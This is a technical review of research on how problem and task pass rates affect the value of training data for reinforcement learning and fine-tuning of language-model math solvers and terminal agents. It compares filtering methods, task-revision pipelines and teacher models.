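Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show in *MagicBeanStalk* that much of a training set can be useless to a strong learner. They ran gpt-oss-120b eight times on each of about 78,000 published math problems. It passed 12.2% of the problems only some of the time, failed 6.3% every time, and passed the rest every time. They then trained one model on a sample of 6,922 problems with the same proportions, and another on only the 862 problems in that sample that gpt-oss-120b had passed some of the time. After about one epoch, the second model was better.

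Another model's pass rates would have been a poor substitute for the learner's. Lu and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5-nano on 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano did not always pass. When they sorted the problems into "never passed", "sometimes passed" and "always passed", 32.3% were in a different category for each model. Some would have changed category on a rerun of the same model, since eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate.

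*DAPO* uses a technique called dynamic sampling to filter out problems that the learner gets all right or all wrong during training. The learner, Qwen2.5-32B, attempts each math problem 16 times, and the system keeps sampling until it has a full batch of problems with mixed results. Without this step, batches contain fewer and fewer such problems as the learner improves, which makes the updates noisier. Adding dynamic sampling raised the score on the AIME 2024 math competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the paper's changes. It was also the last change added, so its effect might have been different in another order.

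Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, went further and also dropped groups that were only slightly mixed. Their learner was Qwen2.5-3B, after brief fine-tuning on 1,100 worked solutions. At each step, they kept only the problems whose pass rate over 16 fresh attempts was inside a chosen band. These are the average scores on five math benchmarks:

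| Pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3% |
| Above 0 and below 100% | 27.3% |
| 10–90% | 28.4% |
| 20–80% | 29.8% |
| 30–70% | 30.1% |
| 40–60% | 29.9% |

With a 7B model, the score was 39.6% without a filter and 41.8% with the 30–70% band. The narrower 40–60% band beat the best result of unfiltered training in fewer than half as many updates, but the learner had to make many more attempts to fill each batch.

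The trend is plausible, but the individual differences are less certain. Dropping only the all-fail groups gave 24.9% and dropping only the all-pass groups gave 24.2%, both worse than no filter, while dropping both gave 27.3%. If all-fail and all-pass groups contribute nothing to training, removing one kind shouldn't hurt. They may have contributed, because the runs also rewarded format and language. Chance probably matters too, since one more correct answer on AIME raises the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points.

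### A theoretical argument for the middle

Bae and colleagues also argue mathematically for intermediate pass rates. Training often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. For any task, one can then calculate the best possible model under that penalty and its distance from the starting model, measured as a KL divergence:

D = ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

Bae and colleagues state that D is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²). This bound is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1, like the information formula in test theory. They conclude that tasks with a pass rate near 50% offer the most to learn.

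The bound is an approximation that works when β is large. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, D is 0.120, slightly below the supposed minimum of 0.125. At the same p and β = 0.1, D is 4.3, while the bound is 12.5. The exact formula also peaks at a different pass rate, p = β − 1/(e^(1/β) − 1), which is 42% for β = 1 and 10% for β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, the same argument therefore favors fairly hard tasks.

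This doesn't mean builders should aim for 10%, because D measures only how far the learner could move if training on the task fully succeeded. It doesn't account for how hard it is to get there from a few attempts, or for whether the change helps on other tasks.

### When the hardest tasks win

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the case for intermediate pass rates. They assume that a builder can afford to label only 10% of a pool of problems. The untrained learner attempts each problem 5 or 10 times, and the builder picks the tenth with the lowest pass rates, the highest, those nearest the median, or a random tenth. Training then uses groups of eight for 1,000 steps. On the math problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose by this many points:

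| Learner | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

Training on the hardest problems also worked best on a second task, tracking objects as people swap them, where the selected tenth was only about 12 problems. The evidence for transfer to harder problems is weak. On 15 competition questions with eight attempts each, the model trained on the hardest tenth solved six, and the untrained model solved five.

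The learners sometimes solved even the hardest problems. Pikus and colleagues report that over the course of training, 30 to 40% of the groups from the hardest tenth of GSM8K were mixed, compared with 4 to 8% from the easiest. Across models and subsets, the share of mixed groups explained about two-thirds of the variation in improvement (R² = 0.66). This result supports choosing tasks with many mixed groups, and on GSM8K the hardest tenth had the most.

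*Chart-RL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about charts, reports a similar result and uses "hard" in much the same sense. Accuracy on its hard tasks started at around 20% and kept rising, and training on them improved results on other benchmarks. Accuracy on the easy tasks soon leveled off near 90%, and training on them made the model about one point worse on both benchmarks.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) classed a problem as hard if the learner failed all eight attempts at it before training. Two Qwen2.5-Math models improved most when trained on medium problems and least when trained on hard ones. Training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set, which also included the hard problems.

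| Experiment | Meaning of "hard" | When the pass rate is measured | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues | Below the chosen band in 16 attempts | At every step | 30–70% |
| Pikus and colleagues | Lowest tenth in 5 or 10 attempts | Once, before training | Hardest tenth |
| *Chart-RL* | About 20% accuracy at the start | Once, before training | Hard tasks |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | No pass in 8 attempts | Once, before training | Easy and medium tasks |

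Accounting for how pass rates change during training resolves most of the disagreement. Suppose the learner improves by 3 logits on every task. A task that starts at 5% ends at 51%, and the chance that eight attempts include both a pass and a failure rises from 34% to 99%. For a task that starts at 80%, the pass rate ends at nearly 99% and that chance falls from 83% to 9%. A task that starts at 0.1% ends at 2%, with a 15% chance. If progress is steady, the best starting point is about 18%, because the learner then reaches 50% halfway through training. A builder who fixes the set in advance should therefore choose harder tasks than one who can choose again at every step, as long as the learner sometimes passes them.

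Bae and colleagues' comparison of filters fits this explanation. When they kept only problems with pass rates of 20–80%, measuring the pass rates once with the untrained learner gave an average score of 26.3%, no better than using every problem. Measuring them once with the stronger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave 28.4%, and updating them during training gave 29.8%. The stronger model's pass rate on the training problems was higher than the learner's at the start of training but lower than the learner's at the end. A fixed reference agent can therefore be a better guide than the learner's own starting pass rate, if it is about as strong as the learner will be midway through training. It would be a much worse guide if it were far stronger than the learner ever becomes.

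### Tests on agent tasks

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used the same difficulty labels to choose training tasks for two models. They took five environments, including a shopping site, a search tool and a household simulation, and split the tasks in each into an easy half and a hard half by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score. They then trained that model and the smaller 3B version on each half. Training on the hard half gave a higher overall test score in four of the five environments for the 7B model, but in only two for the 3B model.

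The difference is clearest in TextCraft, a crafting game with a pass-or-fail reward. Before training, the 7B model passed 16% of the hard test tasks, so at most about 75% of its groups of eight attempts at such tasks could contain both passes and failures. The 3B model passed 2.3%, which put its limit at about 17%. The 7B model reached 81.3% after training on hard tasks and 76.4% after training on easy ones, while the 3B model reached 72.3% after training on hard tasks and 76.9% after training on easy ones.

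The starting pass rate only partly explains which tasks are best to train on. In the household simulation, the 3B model had a pass rate of only 8% on the hard tasks before training, yet training on them beat training on the easy ones by 8.7 points. Training on the easy half and then the hard half gave the highest overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

An agent can also learn from tasks it rarely passes. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) measured each task's starting pass rate over 64 attempts. On 24 tasks, the rate was above zero but no higher than 5%. Given four attempts at each of these tasks, one would expect the untrained model to pass at most four or five of them at least once. After 150 steps of ordinary GRPO, the model passed 21 at least once and 8 in all four attempts.

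The most direct test of a reference agent's pass rate comes from Ivison and colleagues. They trained Qwen3.5-9B separately on many published task sets, for 500 steps with groups of 32. For six of the sets, they also measured the pass rate of Gemini-3-Flash:

| Training set | Gemini's pass rate | Learner on OpenThoughts-TBLite | Learner on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.4% | 20.5% |
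| CLI-Gym | 41% | 61.6% | 24.6% |
| Tmax | 49% | 65.6% | 29.6% |
| TerminalTraj | 54% | 52.5% | 15.9% |
| SWE-Smith | 54% | 60.2% | 27.3% |
| TermiGen | 57% | 54.7% | 21.2% |
| Endless Terminals | 92% | 62.0% | 28.4% |

Endless Terminals is by far the easiest set for Gemini, but training on it produced the second-best learner on both benchmarks. CLI-Gym is the hardest, and the learner trained on it ranked third on one benchmark and fourth on the other. Across the six sets, the rank correlation between Gemini's pass rate and the learner's final score is about −0.2 on one benchmark and −0.1 on the other.

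FACET makes the same point with another reference agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pass rate was 56 points lower on FACET's tasks than on Endless Terminals. After training on FACET, the learner scored 61.3% and 28.8%, nearly the same as after training on Endless Terminals.

Pass rate might still matter if everything else were equal, because the sets also differ in size, subject and quality, and the standard errors are around 2 points. But builders who advertise a low pass rate are inviting people to use it to choose between sets that differ in these ways, and it was almost no help in making that choice.

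Training on the easier set, Endless Terminals, took more compute. By the end of training, the learner had to make seven times as many attempts as a batch needed, because it passed so many tasks on every attempt. On Tmax, far fewer groups of attempts were all passes, but about 40% were all failures. In this comparison, the harder set seems to have helped more by saving compute than by improving the final model.

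How much a task set helps also depends on the model being trained. Training on Tmax raised the 9B model's score on OpenThoughts-TBLite by 16 points. It raised the score of a 27B model from the newer Qwen3.6 series by only 3 points and left that model's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score almost unchanged.

### Tasks the learner never passes

Whether a learner appears never to pass a task depends on how many times it tries. A learner with a true pass rate of 31% still has about a 5% chance of failing eight times in a row. The chance is about the same for 64 straight failures at a pass rate of 4.6%, and for 256 at 1.2%. *POPE* (2026), which studies training on hard problems, uses up to 128 attempts before classifying a problem as hard.

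Pass rate also depends on how much the model is allowed to write. When Lu and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems it failed every time dropped from 33.1% to 10.6%. Many of those problems had looked impossible because the model ran out of tokens.

Some tasks become solvable without any special help, because the learner improves on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that ordinary training let models solve some problems they had at first failed 256 times, although they later lost the ability to solve some of these. In *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026), pass rates improved most on problems that started below 20%, but 10 of the 156 problems were never solved. Removing every task with a pass rate of zero will therefore discard some that would have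 become useful later.

For the others, the learner needs help to get its first success. One method is to show it something that makes the task easier. Lu and colleagues took 98 math problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts and wrote a simpler, related problem for each. When given the worked solution to the simpler problem as an example, the model solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average pass rate rose from 0 to 46.9%. It would probably have solved a few if retried without the example, but far fewer than 78.

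Another method, used in *POPE*, is to give the learner the beginning of a correct solution and let it finish. Both methods turn an all-fail group into a mixed one. The learner must still solve tasks without help afterwards, so only tests without hints can show what it has learned.

A builder can also turn the hard problems into easier training material. Lu and colleagues break each one into simpler parts, write harder versions of those parts and combine them into new problems that the learner passes some of the time. In a controlled comparison, training on these new problems gave a score of 69.2%, compared with 65.3% for the original problems and 63.9% for variations made by simply prompting a strong model.

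The same idea works for tasks at the other extreme, which the learner nearly always passes. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts the learner partway through one of its rare wrong attempts at such a problem, so that it has to recover.

Partial credit also provides a signal. It suits terminal tasks well because an agent can fail most tasks while passing most of the tests, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did on FACET. If the reward is the share of tests passed, attempts that all fail can still receive different rewards, so the agent still gets an update. But the agent may learn to pass the easy tests, such as whether a file exists, and neglect the one that matters. For some Tmax tasks, Ivison and colleagues use graded checks, such as a minimum accuracy, so they can adjust the difficulty by moving the threshold.

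### When a success teaches the wrong thing

A mixed group guarantees an update, but the learner may gain nothing from it. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied math problems that three small models passed less than 10% of the time before training. Pass rates never improved on about half of the problems that had at least one success during training.

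Giving the model more correct attempts to learn from did not close the gap. Chen, He and Zhao tried making sure that every group contained one correct attempt and seven wrong ones, using groups of 64, and fine-tuning the model on correct solutions from another source. The updates from the stubborn problems pointed in different directions from those of the other problems, so progress on the others didn't carry over. The model's reasoning was also worse when it answered the stubborn problems correctly. In one case, it treated a three-dimensional region as a square, made several more mistakes and still arrived at the right volume.

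GRPO gives such accidents a lot of weight, because a single success in a group of eight has the largest possible advantage. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained models on one problem at a time. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved performance on other problems. A few hard ones helped, but many pushed performance below its starting level. The model could learn to earn the reward on a hard problem, but it had to change much more, and what it learned was often a shortcut. On one geometry problem, it just wrote "40", which happened to be correct.

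Training only on hard problems can also make a model lose skills it already had. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that such training steadily increased the share of previously unsolvable problems that a model could solve in 128 attempts. With prolonged training, however, the model forgot easier problems and its pass@1 fell. Whether this is progress depends on whether the goal is to solve new problems occasionally or familiar ones reliably.

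Defective tasks therefore do different damage in training than in a benchmark. A task whose verifier rejects everything lowers a benchmark score, but in GRPO it produces only all-fail groups, which waste compute because the learner learns nothing from them. A verifier that accepts bad work is more harmful because it rewards the learner for a shortcut. One that accepts some correct solutions and rejects others also does harm by training the learner away from good work. Both kinds of verifier can produce mixed groups, so a filter based on pass rates will keep these tasks.

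Repairing Tmax's weak verifiers appears to have made its tasks more useful for training. The 9B learner scored 59.8% on OpenThoughts-TBLite after training on the original tasks and 65.6% after training on the repaired set. That 5.8-point gain is about twice its standard error and larger than the 3.6-point gap between Tmax and Endless Terminals. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gain was 2.3 points, which could easily be chance.

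## Fine-tuning experiments

A model that learns by imitation doesn't have to pass a task itself to learn from it, because it can copy a teacher's successful attempt. If a low pass rate indicates good training material for any training method, it should do so for imitation.

That is true only if the hard tasks end up in the training data and successful attempts at them are better examples than successful attempts at easier tasks.

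### Which tasks survive the filter

Most builders keep only the attempts that pass. Besides making each example more expensive, a low pass rate then changes which tasks the examples come from. Suppose a teacher tries every task once, and passes half of the tasks 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its pass rate is 40%, but seven out of eight successful attempts come from the easier half. More generally, if the tasks' pass rates have mean m and variance v, the average kept example comes from a task with a pass rate of

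m + v/m.

In this case that is 0.4 + 0.09/0.4, or 62.5%.

Shi and colleagues compared six task sets. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass@1 and pass@3 are enough to calculate how often it passed the tasks it solved at least once, the only tasks that could supply a successful example.

| Task set | Pass rate on all tasks | Pass rate on tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| FACET | 27% | 77% |
| Nemotron-Terminal | 41% | 85% |
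| Terminal-Lego | 47% | 96% |
| TerminalWorld | 57% | 70% |
| Tmax | 80% | 93% |
| Endless Terminals | 83% | 95% |

FACET's pass rate is 56 points lower than that of Endless Terminals over all tasks, but only 18 points lower over the solved ones. TerminalWorld has the hardest solved tasks, though its overall pass rate is middling. It comes from recordings of real terminal sessions and is unrelated to Terminal-World.

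Shi and colleagues also found that FACET's pass rate generally fell as instructions got longer and verifiers ran more tests. The 1,200 successes they used for training therefore probably come disproportionately from tasks with fewer requirements, although they think FACET is hard because its tasks have many requirements.

A builder can reduce this tilt by repeating the hard tasks until each has supplied a success, or by keeping failed attempts. Cheng and colleagues, who kept the failures, tested the alternatives on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

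| Training examples | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300 passes | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| 2,300 passes and failures | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| All 5,700 attempts | 15.7% | 21.3% |

With samples of equal size, each model solves two more of the 89 tasks after training on the mixed sample, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding all the failures to the passes gains each model five tasks, which is more convincing. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the failures cover harder tasks and show more recovery from errors. Many of the failures may also have been mislabeled, as their own judges concluded, in which case the filter was removing good examples.

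Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, also trained models on failures alone. They used about 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 on Terminal-Lego, a set of tasks that a language model wrote from Stack Overflow questions. Qwen3-32B rose from 3.4% to 16.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so it evidently learned something useful from the failures, while Qwen3-8B rose only from 2.5% to 3.5%. Successes still seem more useful per attempt, since training on 1,700 passing attempts by the same teacher on other tasks brought the 32B model to 19.1%.

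### Revising tasks until solvers disagree

Instead of measuring a pass rate once the tasks are finished, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CalibForge*, use the results of several agents to revise tasks during construction. Their system works as follows:

1. An authoring agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, starts from a short clue such as a subject and a few tools. It searches technical sites for a concrete problem and writes an instruction, an environment and tests.
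2. The author checks that every test fails at the start and then solves the task itself. It repairs the task until both checks succeed.
3. Other agents, the solvers, each attempt the task once, with a limit of 100 steps and 30 minutes.
4. If the results don't fit a chosen rule, the author reads the trajectories, revises the task and returns to step 2. The system discards a task that still doesn't fit after 50 rounds.

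Meng and colleagues tried two rules. Let y be 1 if a solver passes and 0 if it fails. Under the first rule, at least one of K solvers must pass and at least one must fail:

0 < y₁ + … + y_K < K.

They used three solvers for this: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Under the second rule, a stronger solver must pass and a weaker one must fail:

y_strong = 1 and y_weak = 0.

Here DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the stronger solver and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the weaker one. Both rules reject a task that no solver passes, whereas a rule that selected only for low pass rates would keep it.

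The revisions can make a task harder or easier. In one task, the solvers had to repair corrupted transaction records, and both passed because the instruction described the exact kinds of corruption. The author removed that description, and the weaker solver then failed. In another, three solvers had to compare two exports of a customer database, and all three failed. They had counted a customer as changed even when the only difference was an extra column in one export, but passing the verifier required comparing only the shared columns. Once the author stated this in the instruction, two of the three passed.

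In a third case, the weaker solver passed and the stronger one failed. The task was to fix the encryption in a password manager, and the verifier rejected a valid way of storing the data. The author rewrote the test to accept other layouts. The second and third revisions repaired defects, so the process improves task quality as well as adjusting difficulty.

To test whether this helps training, Meng and colleagues used four methods to build 1,300 tasks each from the same clues. The teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted every task twice. They kept the passing attempts, removed a few for reasons such as excessive length, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on the rest. Before training, this model scored 7.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

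| How the author revised tasks | Examples kept from 2,600 attempts | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Validation alone | 2,466 | 17.60% ± 0.99 |
| Feedback from one solver, no rule | 2,493 | 23.97% ± 1.98 |
| Until solvers disagreed | 2,425 | 29.21% ± 1.12 |
| Until the strong solver passed and the weak one failed | 2,561 | 30.71% ± 2.28 |

This is the best-controlled fine-tuning result on the question, because the clues, teacher, number of tasks and training method are the same throughout. The improvement over validation alone is far larger than the standard errors. Each rule beats feedback from a single solver by a little more than two standard errors, but the two rules are too close to rank. The standard errors come from three evaluation runs, so they don't include variation between training runs.

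The middle column shows a problem with choosing training tasks by a low pass rate. Meng and colleagues kept only passing attempts, so the teacher must have passed at least 93% of its attempts in every variant, and at least 98% in the one with the best result. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the reference agent, all four sets look easy, and a builder looking for a low pass rate would have rejected them all. The difference between the variants shows up only in other agents' results.

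The tasks may still demand more from the teacher than its pass rate suggests. On the full collection of 5,431 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a median of 5,300 tokens of reasoning per attempt, the most of any set in the comparison. CLI-Gym had the second-highest median, at 4,000 tokens, although it took more steps (28 against 21).

It is less clear that the finished tasks reliably separate the two solvers. Only 19% of the validated tasks met the strong-pass, weak-fail rule in the first round, and most of the others missed it because both solvers passed. The share that had met the rule rose to 54% by the fifth round and 93% by the twentieth. The system eventually kept 96% of the validated tasks.

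Repeated tries alone could produce similar figures, so these don't establish that revision worked. Suppose that nobody revised anything, and that the stronger solver passed each task 95% of the time and the weaker one 80%. The stronger solver would pass while the weaker one failed on 19% of tasks in the first round, on 65% within five rounds and on over 98% within twenty. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a result from one attempt per solver may not repeat. Their later audit found that 37 of the 1,300 tasks built with the disagreement rule had not met it.

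The training gain is well supported, but its cause is uncertain. The tasks may have become more useful because a weaker agent now struggles with them. They may also have become clearer and better tested because the author had to keep revising them, while the author in the single-solver variant could stop at any time. Running both solvers several times on the finished tasks would show whether their pass rates differ. A variant with the same number of revisions but no rule would show how much of the gain comes from revision alone.

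The advantage also appeared in one reinforcement learning experiment. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with GRPO on 1,024 tasks from each of three sources. Over the first 280 steps, the model generally scored higher when trained on tasks built with the two rules than on tasks built with validation alone or with feedback from one solver.

### Comparing published task sets

Meng and colleagues also trained the same model on several published sets, using the same teacher and recipe, which allows a rough test of pass rate as a guide to a set's training value. DeepSeek-V3.2 had nearly the same pass rate on Endless Terminals and TermiGen. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the trained model scored 18.7% after training on Endless Terminals and 27.7% after training on TermiGen. On version 2.0 the scores were closer, at 19.5% and 23.6%, a gap only slightly larger than its standard error. The size of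 the true gap is therefore uncertain, but the two pass rates did not indicate one.

Gemini-3-Flash would have been a better guide to this pair because its pass rate is much lower on TermiGen, which fits the usual argument. But its pass rates are a poor guide to the other sets. The table also includes the scores that Ivison and colleagues got from reinforcement learning with another model, Qwen3.5-9B. Both scores are on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

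| Training set | Gemini-3-Flash's pass rate | Score after fine-tuning | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLI-Gym | 41% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| TerminalTraj | 54% | 24.7% | 15.9% |
| TermiGen | 57% | 27.7% | 21.2% |
| Endless Terminals | 92% | 18.7% | 28.4% |

Among the first three sets, fine-tuning worked better the easier the set was for Gemini. Across all four sets, the rank correlation between pass rate and fine-tuned score is −0.2, about as weak as the correlation for reinforcement learning.

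The sets rank in nearly opposite orders in the last two columns, with a rank correlation of −0.8. Endless Terminals was the worst of these sets for fine-tuning and the best for reinforcement learning. Four sets and two different learners are not enough to establish a pattern, but if a set's difficulty largely determined how much a model learns from it, the two rankings should agree at least roughly.

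The sets differ in many other ways. File operations account for 41% of Endless Terminals, debugging accounts for 67% of CLI-Gym, and the number of tasks varies too. But size alone probably doesn't explain CalibForge's lead, because fine-tuning on its full collection gave a score of 31.8%, hardly more than the 30.7% from the 1,300 tasks built with the strong-pass, weak-fail rule.

The choice of task set also matters more on some benchmarks than on others. With the stronger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, CalibForge led the next-best set by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but by only 0.4 on SWE-bench Pro.

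The best evidence for low pass rates comes from comparing Terminal-World with two other task sets. All three used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher in the Terminus 2 harness and trained Qwen3 models. Terminal-Lego's pass rate is estimated from the 12,800 successes and 2,500 failures in its training data. The scores are on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Training set | Teacher's pass rate | Examples | 8B model | 32B model |
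|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-World | 40% | 5,700 | 15.7% | 31.5% |
| Nemotron-Terminal | 80% | 490,500 | 13.5% | 27.0% |
| Terminal-Lego | 84% | 15,300 | 11.8% | 24.3% |

The set with the lowest pass rate produced the best models from the fewest examples. Terminal-World leads Nemotron-Terminal by only four of 89 tasks for the 32B model and two for the 8B model, but even a tie would be impressive with 1.2% as much data. However, the three groups used different training settings, and Terminal-World's teacher worked from guidelines. Nemotron-Terminal's pass rate also excludes the many training prompts that have no tests.

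The order of the last two rows reverses when the training sets are the same size. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on each of three 15,000-example samples from Nemotron-Terminal, and the resulting models scored 17.2%, 17.9% and 19.9%. The model trained on Terminal-Lego scored 24.3%, even though the teacher passed its tasks slightly more often.

Cheng and colleagues also compared equal-sized subsets of their own data. Terminal-World tasks draw on a single skill, a group of related skills, or a chain of skills from different fields. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of one kind, the 14B model scored 13.5%, 14.6% and 15.7%, in that order, and the 8B model scored 9.0%, 10.1% and 10.1%. The more complex tasks gave higher scores, but each step up in complexity raised the score by the equivalent of at most one benchmark task.

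Fine-tuning on 1,200 FACET examples produced clear gains at every model size that Shi and colleagues tried. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-4B rose from 17.6% to 24.7%, the 9B model from 27.3% to 35.6%, and the 27B model from 40.8% to 47.6%. These gains show that FACET is useful training data. People often cite results like these in favor of hard tasks, but Shi and colleagues didn't train the same models on 1,200 successes from an easier set, which would be needed to credit the gains to FACET's low pass rate.

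The *CalibForge* experiment suggests what such a control might find. Fine-tuning on its tasks that had only been validated raised a different model's score by 9.7 points, although the teacher passed at least 94% of its attempts at those tasks. That model started from a lower score and was trained on twice as many examples, so the gains aren't directly comparable. But a gain of seven or eight points doesn't require tasks that the teacher usually fails.

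In a talk, Snorkel AI, which sells training data, described a matched comparison that found an improvement of about 6% from accepted tasks and about 1% from rejected ones. The talk leaves out key details, and the accepted tasks may be better made, so the result is weak evidence about difficulty.

### The same tasks with different teachers

If examples were good because their tasks were hard, successful attempts at the same tasks should be about equally useful. Yang and colleagues tested this by selecting 8,100 Terminal-Lego tasks that four teachers had all passed and training the same two models on each teacher's attempts. The scores are again on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

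| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per attempt | 8B learner | 32B learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Learners performed worst with the strongest teacher and best with the weakest. The tasks were identical and every attempt passed, so neither task difficulty nor solution correctness can explain the 5-point range for the 32B model.

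Yang and colleagues think the difference lies in how openly a teacher checks its surroundings. They measure the share of actions that follow a look at a related file or folder, such as running a script after reading it. The share was 13.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.5% for Opus. A very capable model can often guess what a file contains and go straight to the solution, but a weaker learner that copies this will guess wrong more often.

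DeepSeek's attempts were nearly twice as long as Opus's, so length is an alternative explanation. But when Yang and colleagues selected among DeepSeek's own successes on the same tasks, the 32B model scored 13.9% when trained on the shortest and 12.7% when trained on the longest. It scored 14.6% when trained on attempts with more checking and 11.8% on those with less. These differences are small for a benchmark of 89 tasks, but their direction favors checking over length as the explanation.

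They also trained the learner to imitate only some of the turns in DeepSeek's attempts, though it could still read all of them. Not training on turns with relevant checks lowered the 32B model's score from 20.6% to 17.2%, while not training on the same number of random turns lowered it to 19.1%.

In the experiment most useful to builders, Yang and colleagues told the teacher, Opus, to inspect the environment thoroughly before modifying anything, then collected new attempts at the same 8,100 tasks. The share of actions with a relevant check rose to 6.6%, and the 32B learner's score rose by about 4 points to 19.5%. On roughly 15,000 Terminal-Lego tasks, the new instructions also raised Opus's pass rate from 88.7% to 95.4%. Terminal-World's guidelines likewise improved both the teacher's pass rate and its examples.

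Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) found similar habits in Opus on software tasks. In *AGENTLENS*, they scored the quality of 1,815 attempts by eight models at 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, they combined several passing attempts into a map of known routes to a solution. They then scored other attempts on how well the model followed one of those routes and whether it explored, edited and tested in a sensible order.

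Of the 1,136 passing attempts, 10.7% scored so low that Sahoo and colleagues call them lucky. In 19 of these, 17 of them from Opus 4.6, the model made a quick fix and never checked it. GPT-4.1 had the opposite problem of working too long, and in one attempt it made a one-line fix, ran the tests successfully, and then took 57 more steps looking through the same folders. A filter that keeps every passing attempt would put both kinds in the training data.

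Sahoo and colleagues found no correlation between a task's difficulty, measured by its share of failed attempts, and the average quality of its passing attempts (r = 0.00). If harder tasks led to better examples, their passing attempts should have scored higher.

That is direct evidence against the assumption behind choosing hard tasks, but with 47 tasks, the 95% range for the correlation is about −0.29 to 0.29, so a modest relationship could exist in either direction. The hardest tasks are also missing, because a task needed at least five passing attempts to be included. The score compares each attempt with other passes at the same task, so it might not show when a task's passing attempts are all clumsy or all unusually good.

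It is also unknown whether a model learns more from attempts that score well. To find out, Sahoo and colleagues propose training one copy of a model on high-scoring passing attempts and another on the same number of randomly chosen passing attempts, then testing both on new tasks.
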